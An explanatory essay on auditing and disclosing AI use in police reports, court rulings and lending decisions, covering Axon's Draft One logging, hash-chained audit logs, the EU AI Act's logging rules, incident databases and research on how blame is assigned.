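Draft One is a product of Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police. EFF examined it in July 2025, using Axon's manuals and public records from police agencies. The camera's audio goes to Axon's servers, where software transcribes it and a version of ChatGPT turns the transcript into a narrative. The program does not use the video, and it leaves bracketed gaps where the officer should add what the microphone could not pick up.

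The officer edits the text, types their name under a statement that they have reviewed it, and copies it into the police records system. At the time of EFF's investigation, the draft disappeared as soon as the officer closed the window. If a report said that someone "made a threatening gesture", only the officer's memory could settle whether the officer had seen the gesture or the software had inferred it from the dialogue.

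A log still recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but EFF found no way for a department to export a list of all its AI-assisted reports. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, said they could not produce one. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a disclosure at the bottom of each AI-assisted report, so it was able to search for the words "Draft One" and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months.

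An Axon product manager explained at a roundtable that the company kept no drafts "by design", because it did not want to "create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. He also gave a more defensible reason, which was that agencies need not worry about extra copies "floating around". A colleague compared Draft One to a word processor, arguing that nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report. EFF replied that a Draft One report, unlike a word-processor draft, has two authors. EFF's argument is better, because the officer is the only one of those authors who can testify.

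In a statement about Draft One, Axon said its safeguards make the program's use "visible at every stage". The log supports that claim, but knowing that an officer used Draft One isn't enough to tell which sentences the program wrote.

### What changed after California's law

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes a setting, announced for December 2025, that retains original drafts. California has required police to retain them since January 2026. The setting is off by default and available only to American agencies. It saves the text as the officer first saw it but not the edited versions, so an auditor can compare the draft with the filed report but can't see who made each change or when.

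The setting also leaves out part of the input. Officers can type or dictate extra details before the program writes the draft, and departments can let them generate a draft without any recording. Axon logs only that the officer supplied details and does not store the details themselves. If a draft mentions a knife that nobody on the recording mentions, the officer may have added it or the model may have invented it, and the saved draft doesn't show which.

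The logs have improved more. Axon (2025) announced usage reports that departments can run themselves, which addresses one of EFF's complaints. Each request now leaves an entry with the officer's name, the recordings used, the type of incident and the level of the charge. By default, Draft One does not write reports on felonies or arrests, and the log would show if an officer got around this by re-entering a felony as something less serious. The log entry remains even if an officer deletes the disclosure footer from the report.

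Officers can use part of a Draft One draft without signing for it, because they can copy the text in pieces of up to 250 characters and the software prompts for a signature only once they have copied half. An auditor should look for draft requests with no signature after them. Officers will have discarded most of these drafts, but parts of others may have ended up in reports.

Police departments can also switch off some safeguards. Tekendra Parmar reported in Mother Jones that police were doing this and that many departments did not disclose their use of AI, according to Marketplace's *Police depts. are quietly disabling AI report safeguards* (2025). Axon logs changes to the settings, so an auditor could find out who turned off a safeguard and when.

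### A log for one report

A useful log would contain the following entries for an invented report, in which Officer Dunn answers a call about a dispute in a shop:

| Part of the log | Entry |
|---|---|
| User | Officer Dunn, on her own department account |
| Time | Draft requested at 16:01:50, delivered at 16:02:10 |
| Model version | Release number, settings and the supplier's standing instructions |
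| Input | The recording, its transcript and Dunn's typed note: "he had something in his hand" |
| Full output | All 400 words, including "Mr Cole was holding a knife" |
| Edits | At 16:04:30 Dunn changes "a knife" to "his phone"; at 16:06:00 she adds 30 words about the shop's layout |
| Final text | All 430 words, as filed |
| Sign-off | Dunn, at 16:08:10, with the wording of the statement she signed |

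Mr Cole's lawyer could see from this record that the model added the mention of a knife, since Dunn's note said only "something". The model version matters because a later release might not repeat the mistake if someone tried to reproduce it.

An auditor could calculate two measures from such a log. One is the share of the draft that the officer left unchanged:

unchanged share = draft words that survive in their original order ÷ words in the draft

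An ordinary file-comparison program can count the surviving words. Dunn replaced two of the 400, so the share is 99.5%. This figure makes her look as if she accepted the draft unread, although she corrected its most serious error. An officer who only moved a 60-word paragraph would score 85% without correcting anything.

Axon's own version of this measure has the same weakness. Departments can require officers to change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words before they submit a report. Moving words and filling in the bracketed gaps both count as changes, so an officer could meet the 10% requirement on a 400-word draft by filling five gaps with eight words each. An auditor should use the percentage to choose which reports to read, then look at what the officer changed. Forty consecutive reports with no changes would be a good place to start.

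The other measure is the time from output to signature, which was six minutes for Dunn. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, her draft takes 100 seconds to read, so she had time to read it and replay part of the recording. If she had signed after 15 seconds, she could not have read it all. A gap of an hour would show little because she might have spent it on another call.

Both measures depend on where the officer edits the draft. In Aurora, Colorado, officers typically paste it into Word, revise it there and then transfer it to the department's records system, a police spokesman told Westword. Officers sign in Draft One before copying the whole text, so in Aurora the signature comes before most of the editing. An officer who spent twenty minutes revising in Word would look careless in Axon's log. An auditor there needs the filed report and its filing time from the records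 system.

### Making changes to the log detectable

A log is weak evidence if the people it concerns can rewrite it. A hash chain makes rewriting detectable by using a hash function, which turns any file into a short code. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different code, and with a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same code.

In a chain, the function calculates each fingerprint from the new entry together with the fingerprint of the entry before:

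fingerprintₙ = H(entryₙ, fingerprintₙ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function. Real fingerprints often have 64 characters, but these invented ones have four:

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI draft, 16:02 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Dunn's signed report, 16:08 | 7c1e | b405 |
| 3 | Another officer's draft, 16:20 | b405 | 19d8 |

Suppose two weeks later a supervisor replaces Dunn's report with one that mentions the knife again, and gives it the original time of 16:08. The fingerprint of entry 2 changes to, say, e2a7. But entry 3 still contains the old fingerprint, b405, so a program that rechecks the chain will find the mismatch.

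A supervisor who controlled the whole log could recalculate entry 3 and everything after it in seconds. Someone outside the department therefore needs to receive the latest fingerprint every day. If that person has held 19d8 since the day of the report, the rewritten chain will not match it.

A court clerk or a state auditor would be a sensible choice, since neither writes the reports nor sells the software. The fingerprint alone reveals almost nothing about the report, so sending it raises few privacy concerns. But it can't restore a draft the department has destroyed, so the outside body should hold an encrypted copy of the full log and open it only on a judge's order.

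The chain protects an entry only after someone makes it. If Dunn types a false note at 16:01, the chain will preserve it. People can still correct honest mistakes by adding a new entry and leaving the old one in place. If the Mississippi court had kept Judge Wingate's orders in such a chain, the original would have stayed in place and the replacement dated 20 July would have appeared as a later entry.

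### The EU's logging rules

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. The records must help identify risks and let both the supplier and the organisation using the system monitor how it works. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, which includes police face searches. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. They need not include the other candidates the search returned.

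Article 19 requires suppliers to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of organisations that use the systems. Both must keep them for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Six months is short for a legal dispute. Craig Johnson's trial in Maryland began a year after the robbery, and US lenders must keep application records for 25 months.

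None of these articles requires an employer or a bank to save a system's full output or a person's edits, or to make the log tamper-evident. They also do not give a rejected applicant the right to see the log. The articles might not cover a European version of Draft One, because the Act's list of high-risk policing uses does not mention writing reports. The duties begin in December 2027 for hiring, credit and policing systems.

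### Tests of logs in use

Few researchers have tested such logs in a working office. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, studied Draft One at the police department in Manchester, New Hampshire, where only some officers had access to it. He compared the times at which officers started and filed their reports and found no improvement in speed, according to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026). Auditors can therefore use ordinary time stamps to test a supplier's claims about speed, but not to find out whether the reports were accurate or how much of them the officers wrote.

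Checking accuracy requires comparison with other evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* reports that Boulder's police tried a monthly audit comparing AI-generated reports with video footage, and that Oklahoma City's police tried comparing them with officer-written reports. There seems to be no published audit that uses retained Draft One drafts to measure what officers changed. The setting that saves those drafts is about a year old, and a department has to choose to turn it on.

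A log also can't show that anyone read the text with care. The same memo describes an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University in which experienced police officers corrected prewritten reports that contained false details, omissions and events in the wrong order. They missed many of the problems, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. The officers had no training in editing AI text and no real case depended on their work, so officers on duty might do better. But these officers had been asked to look for errors and still missed them, and a log of their session would have recorded plenty of time and many edits.

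People can also edit one part of a draft carefully and overlook a mistake in another. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) studied people who revised AI-written descriptions of videos for blind viewers. Most restored an obvious missing instruction to the description of a cooking video, but only two of 15 changed a description that put a detail in the wrong place.

Draft One has an optional attention test that inserts absurd sentences, such as one about an international spy network of "highly trained squirrels". Officers must remove them before submitting the report. The Federation points out in its memo that these errors are unlike the ones AI tends to make, so catching them may not mean much. A better measure would be how many remained when the officer first tried to submit the report, since an officer who had read the draft would already have deleted them.

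### Use on a personal account

A department's log records only the use of the department's own software. The Federation's memo reports that some officers use free public chatbots on their own, as the immigration agent in Chicago did with ChatGPT. This use doesn't appear in the log, so an empty log is weak evidence that an officer worked without AI.

Better logging could make this worse. An officer who knows the department saves every prompt may prefer a private account, where her supervisor can't see what she asked. The memo recommends that departments explicitly ban public AI tools. A ban would make the rule clear, but Judge Neals's intern used ChatGPT despite one. Giving staff an approved program that works well would probably help more, because they would have much less reason to use other tools.

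### Objections to keeping drafts

Privacy is the most serious objection. A body camera records victims, children and bystanders, often in their homes, and a draft may contain an accusation that the officer rightly took out. Some of Axon's retention rules add to the problem, because drafts in one of its products, Axon Standards, cannot be deleted, and drafts with no linked recording are kept indefinitely. A better system would delete the text when the law requires it and keep only the fingerprint and the time of deletion, so the chain stays intact.

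Privilege, the right to keep certain communications confidential, matters more for judges and lawyers than for police. A judge's prompts could reveal doubts she later resolved, and a lawyer's could reveal strategy. A court could keep its logs sealed and have a different judge inspect them if a party had a specific reason to suspect that AI decided the case.

Police need such protection less because their reports are written for others to use. They might still worry that a defence lawyer would present the model's mistake as the officer's earlier account. California's law addresses this by not treating the AI's draft as an officer's statement, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory.

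Drafts cost very little to store. A 400-word draft takes up about 2.5 kilobytes, so 100,000 of them would need about 250 megabytes, less than an hour of body-camera video typically does. The main expense is staff time. If someone spent ten minutes checking each draft for private information before releasing it, Palm Beach County's 3,000 reports would take 500 hours. But a department needs to check a draft only when somebody asks for it, and in many cases nobody will.

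### Records held elsewhere

An investigator who finds no log, or doubts the one she has, can look for traces in other places:

- Network records may show that an office computer connected to a chatbot's website at 16:55 and how much data it sent. They usually do not show the words, because the connection is encrypted, and they miss a phone on its own mobile connection.
- Account records may contain the prompts and answers themselves. The user can often export them, but may have deleted them. Getting them from the company that runs the chatbot will probably take a court order, and the company may no longer have them.
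- A document's version history may show 200 words arriving in a single paste. The words could have come from an old template, so the investigator should compare them with the office's standard letters.
- Suppliers may hold usage data that their customers cannot see, as well as invoices that show when an office bought an AI feature.

In Ms Hale's case, the bank's network would have no record of Mr Ortiz's chatbot, because he used his own phone. But he had to get the letter from the phone to the bank's system. If he emailed it to himself, the mail server would have a message that arrived shortly before he signed and already contained the unexplained reason about her employment.

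A supplier can hold records of AI use that its customer can't easily find. In 2024, a journalist asked police in Frederick, Colorado, for their AI-written reports, and the police struggled to find them. Axon, their supplier, first told them that no filter existed. It then wrote that it tracked "which reports use Draft One internally" and exported the data for them, as EFF learned from their emails.

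Axon has also studied what officers change in the drafts. According to Axon (2025), for agencies in a data-sharing programme, a language model compares the draft with the submitted report and summarises the edits. The company removes personal details and may keep the summaries for up to seven years, unless the agency asks it to delete them sooner. The summaries probably could not show who wrote a particular sentence, but they might show which kinds of mistake officers correct most often.

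## How concealment weakens oversight of AI

Axon can make such comparisons because it holds both versions of a report. An organisation whose files don't show which decisions involved AI can't tell whether the software improves its work.

### Error rates

Suppose a benefits office makes 1,000 decisions. AI shapes 400 of them and 10% of those are wrong, while staff working alone get 5% of the other 600 wrong. Staff record the AI's part in only 100 of the 400 cases. If those 100 are typical, the office's files will give a misleading picture:

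| | Decisions | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted, in fact | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| Unassisted, in fact | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| AI-assisted, according to the files | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Unassisted, according to the files | 900 | 60 | 6.7% |

The gap between AI and people shrinks from 5 percentage points to 3.3. In general:

apparent gap = true gap × (unassisted decisions ÷ decisions recorded as unassisted)

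The smaller gap is also harder to distinguish from chance. With complete records, the 5-point gap would be nearly three times its standard error of 1.7 points. With the incomplete records, the 3.3-point gap is barely larger than its standard error of 3.1 points, so an auditor could not rule out that the AI made no difference.

If the office's overall error rate was 5% before anyone used AI, managers would notice the rise to 7%. But most of the extra errors would appear in files that credit people alone, so managers might pay for staff training and leave the software as it is.

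The recorded cases may not be typical, which can distort the figures much more. If the staff who record AI use are the careful ones who check its output, their 100 cases might contain only four errors. The recorded error rate would then be 4% with AI and 7.3% without it, and the office might decide to use more AI. If staff instead admit to AI use mainly after someone finds a mistake, the 100 cases might contain 25 errors, and the AI would look far worse than it is.

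Concealment can hide benefits in the same way. If 5% of the AI-assisted decisions had been wrong, compared with 10% of the others, concealment would have shrunk the measured gap by the same third. People who think the software works well therefore have as much reason as its critics to want accurate records.

The arithmetic is certain, but nobody seems to have measured this distortion in a real office. To do so, researchers would need a complete log of AI use and an independent check of which decisions were wrong.

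### How the known cases came to light

The known cases are a poor sample of hidden AI use because of the ways in which people found them:

| What revealed the AI's part | Examples | What this would miss |
|---|---|---|
| An invented fact or source | The rulings by Judges Wingate and Neals, the Montreal arbitrator's award, the West Midlands football briefing | AI text that is correct, or wrong in a way that is hard to check |
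| A records request by outsiders | Miami's face searches | Use that nobody logged, and companies that need not answer such requests |
| Evidence that prosecutors handed over | The face searches for Tolbert and Miles | Cases that end in an early guilty plea |
| A camera recording | The immigration agent's use of ChatGPT | Use out of the camera's view |

The police cases are somewhat more varied than the court ones. Search logs list both successful and mistaken searches, so reporters could find hidden searches that had led to the right person. The best-documented court cases all began when somebody noticed an error, so they show that undisclosed AI drafting can go badly wrong, but not how often it does.

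Better software could make undisclosed AI use look rarer than it is. Suppose judges' staff produce 1,000 undisclosed AI drafts a year, 4% of them contain an invented precedent, and lawyers notice half of these. They will find 20 cases. If a newer model invents precedents in only 0.4% of drafts, staff produce 3,000 drafts with it, and lawyers still notice half of the invented precedents, they will find six cases, although undisclosed use has tripled.

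The new drafts might still contain subtler faults. If a chatbot's summary left out the losing side's best argument, the judgment would read as if the judge had found that argument unimportant.

### Incident databases

Researchers and regulators often rely on public databases of AI failures, but these can miss concealed AI use. Damien Charlotin collects court cases that involve material invented or misrepresented by AI. Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs* reports that he had about 1,600 examples from 35 countries by mid-2026, including 1,116 from the United States. One is *H. C. v. Contreras*, in which a California appeals court reversed a judgment in May 2026. Charlotin lists both a lawyer and a judge as having used AI, but gives the tool only as "implied", so the entry seems to rest on an inference from the errors. The database would not include a judge whose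 AI draft contained no such errors.

General databases cover more kinds of harm but depend heavily on the press. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It describes six filters that an incident must pass: the harm must be detectable, someone must recognise it as an AI failure, a record must survive, someone must report it, the database must pick up the report, and the incident must fit the database's definition.

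If half of the incidents reaching each of the six filters passed it, one in 64 would reach the database. Concealment acts mainly on the second filter, which is whether people recognise an incident as an AI failure. If concealment cut the share they recognise from 50% to 5%, only one in 640 would reach the database.

Mengesha and colleagues still consider the counts in incident databases a reasonable minimum for most kinds of harm. Trends are harder to interpret, because a rising count can mean more harm, more use of AI or more reporting. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, suggests that under-reporting probably grows as AI becomes routine and individual incidents attract less coverage. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that databases may contain few examples of unauthorised AI use at work, even if it is very common, because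 people may hide it.

A database can also exaggerate AI's role in the cases it does contain. The OECD monitor's entry on the West Midlands briefing, *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology*, concludes that Copilot's malfunction "directly led to harm", but according to the chief inspector of constabulary, Copilot was only part of the cause. The monitor labels its explanation as AI-generated, so readers at least know to check it.

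### Contesting a tool nobody mentioned

Because the software's role was concealed, Ms Hale could not contest it, and her bank lost a chance to find a fault that affected other people. Suppose the software missed an applicant's second job in 200 applications, and ten of those applicants complained. The bank will probably treat the complaints as ten unrelated slips if its files list a clerk as the person who checked each income. If the files list the software instead, the second or third complaint should prompt someone to test it and reopen the rest of the 200 cases.

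The evidence for this harm is strongest in policing, where most of the defendants The Washington Post reached had not known that police had used facial recognition software in their cases. Nobody has shown how many of them could have won if they had known. Some would have lost anyway, because the software had found the right person.

### Blame

The person who signs a decision may take the blame for a system that she did not choose. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses that term for someone who bears responsibility for a failure despite having little control over the automated system behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that protects the driver in a crash, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the person nearest to it.

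Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the pumps. Newspapers blamed "human error". Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but argues that the coverage drew attention away from the control room's designers and managers who had ignored earlier problems with clogged filters.

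Historical examples show only that blame can fall this way, but some experiments suggest a general tendency. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,800 people to assign responsibility for mistakes by a two-member bank lending team. Participants gave the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility on a 100-point scale when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, apparently because they thought the AI had less freedom to act differently. They did this even when they imagined being that human.

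Those participants knew about the AI, whereas someone who reads a misleading record sees only the signer. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) provides the closest evidence on how leaving a party out of an account affects blame. Participants gave the human user an average of 50 points of blame when the account did not mention the AI's developer and 36 when it did. That difference was only just statistically significant. No experiment here compares an official record that mentions the AI with one that omits it.

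Disclosing an AI's role would not always move blame to the company that made the AI. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, ran an experiment with 199 mock jurors, 36% of whom assigned some fault to an AI system. When the researchers explained that an AI cannot bear legal fault, that blame often moved to the person who had used the AI, or even to the victim. Colorado's new law addresses part of this problem by dividing fault in discrimination cases between a system's developer and the organisation that used it, according to how much each contributed. But a rejected applicant can benefit from this only if she knows that a system was used.

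Mr Ortiz only partly fits Elish's description. He did not choose the software that misread the payslips, and his screen showed no warning. But he could have opened the payslips, and he himself decided to paste his notes into a chatbot.

### Green's argument

Laws often respond to these risks by requiring a person to oversee the AI. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argues that they can make matters worse. He cites evidence that people cannot reliably spot an algorithm's mistakes and often override it when it is right. If so, requiring a human reviewer does little to prevent harm but reassures the public and makes a flawed system easier to adopt. When something goes wrong, managers and suppliers can blame the reviewer.

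In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. Judges had to use their own discretion and receive a written list of concerns about the tool. Green replies that there is no reason to show judges the score if they would reach the same sentence without it, and that the score has to influence sentences if it is supposed to improve them.

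Green also cites a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, although he had admitted that the department's system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible than the detectives because they had chosen to use the system.

The policies Green criticises reassure people that a human is checking the AI. Concealment weakens oversight further, because a record that leaves out the AI gives people no reason to think anything needs checking.

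One reply to Green is that his evidence does not justify giving up on human reviewers, though he does not propose removing them. Wilson and colleagues, who largely agree with him, cite a review of over a hundred studies in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. But such a team can still do better than its weaker member. In Dane County, the judges made better decisions than the risk software, so removing them would have been a mistake.

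*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) takes a more constructive approach, proposing to judge oversight by whether it reduces risk and asking when it does. Offices can test whether their oversight works by planting known errors. Green himself calls the potential of better oversight an "open empirical question". His argument is therefore strong against laws that require a human signature without evidence that it helps, but much weaker against review that an office has tested.

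Green proposes that agencies justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence to support any human review, and get public approval before using it. Secret use would undermine this safeguard too, because an agency cannot seek approval for a chatbot it does not know its staff are using.

### The case against disclosure

Opponents of disclosure argue that whoever signs a decision is responsible for it, whatever tools they used. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales takes this view in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025). Judges are personally responsible for everything issued in their name and must always read the underlying documents, but are "not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work" behind a judgment.

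This is a good argument when the judge has read the documents and gives full reasons. If she misstates the law, the losing side can appeal on the text of the judgment, whoever drafted it. But responsibility only determines who must answer for a mistake once somebody has found it. It also means less when the signer could not have understood or changed what the software did. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a "tracing" condition for responsibility, which a named manager fails if he neither understands the system nor can change it. A loan officer who sees only an amber flag is in a similar position.

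Judges do not tell the parties what their law clerks drafted, so it may seem odd to single out AI for disclosure. Schlegel, in *You Already Know How to Do This*, reassures fellow judges that anyone who has worked with a clerk already knows how to work with AI. The comparison holds for checking citations, verifying facts and revising drafts. It also holds for privacy, because both kinds of draft are part of the judge's deliberation. Texas Bar Practice's *Responsible AI Use for Judges* warns that a judge may become "anchored" to an AI's answer, and the same danger applies to a clerk's memo.

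The comparison between software and a clerk fails in other ways. Schlegel concedes in *The tool followed my instructions* that the software did what he asked, whereas his clerk "understood the assignment". A clerk can tell a judge she has asked the wrong question, and can later explain how a mistake got into a draft. A clerk's misunderstanding also usually affects only one judge's cases, while a fault in a popular model could affect hundreds of courts. Those courts' matching errors might look like independent agreement about the law.

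Comparing AI to a judge's clerk may justify not disclosing who drafted a particular paragraph. But judges' use of clerks is public knowledge, so a court that applied the comparison consistently would still announce that its judges use AI and name the programs. The comparison does little to justify concealment by police or lenders. A face search suggests who committed a crime, so it is more like a witness's tip than a clerk's draft, and a credit score can decide the outcome before anyone drafts a letter.

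Another objection is that blanket notices are useless, but this is a reason to write better ones. Ms Hale would have learned almost nothing from "We may use AI to process your application". Wisconsin's list of concerns about COMPAS has a similar weakness, because a judge cannot tell from general warnings whether the score in front of her is wrong. If the bank had instead written "software read your payslips and recorded a monthly income of $2,900", Ms Hale could have spotted the mistake at once.

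Disclosure may also deter people from using helpful tools, because people who admit to using AI are trusted less, and the online workers used it less when they were watched. If a disclosure rule had stopped the Los Angeles caseworkers from using their chatbot, they would have made many more mistakes.

Nobody seems to have measured whether disclosure rules have this effect in courts or public offices. After Judge Neals put his ban on AI in writing, other judges and law professors said embracing the technology was wiser, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). But he was responding to the exposure of hidden use, so his ban is weak evidence of the effect of routine disclosure.

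Staff may be less afraid of a log that only auditors can read than of a notice on every letter. An office could record all AI use in such a log and tell the people affected only when the AI had supplied a fact, a score or a reason. Ms Hale would then have learned about the document software, while a caseworker who used a chatbot to correct her grammar would not have had to tell her clients.
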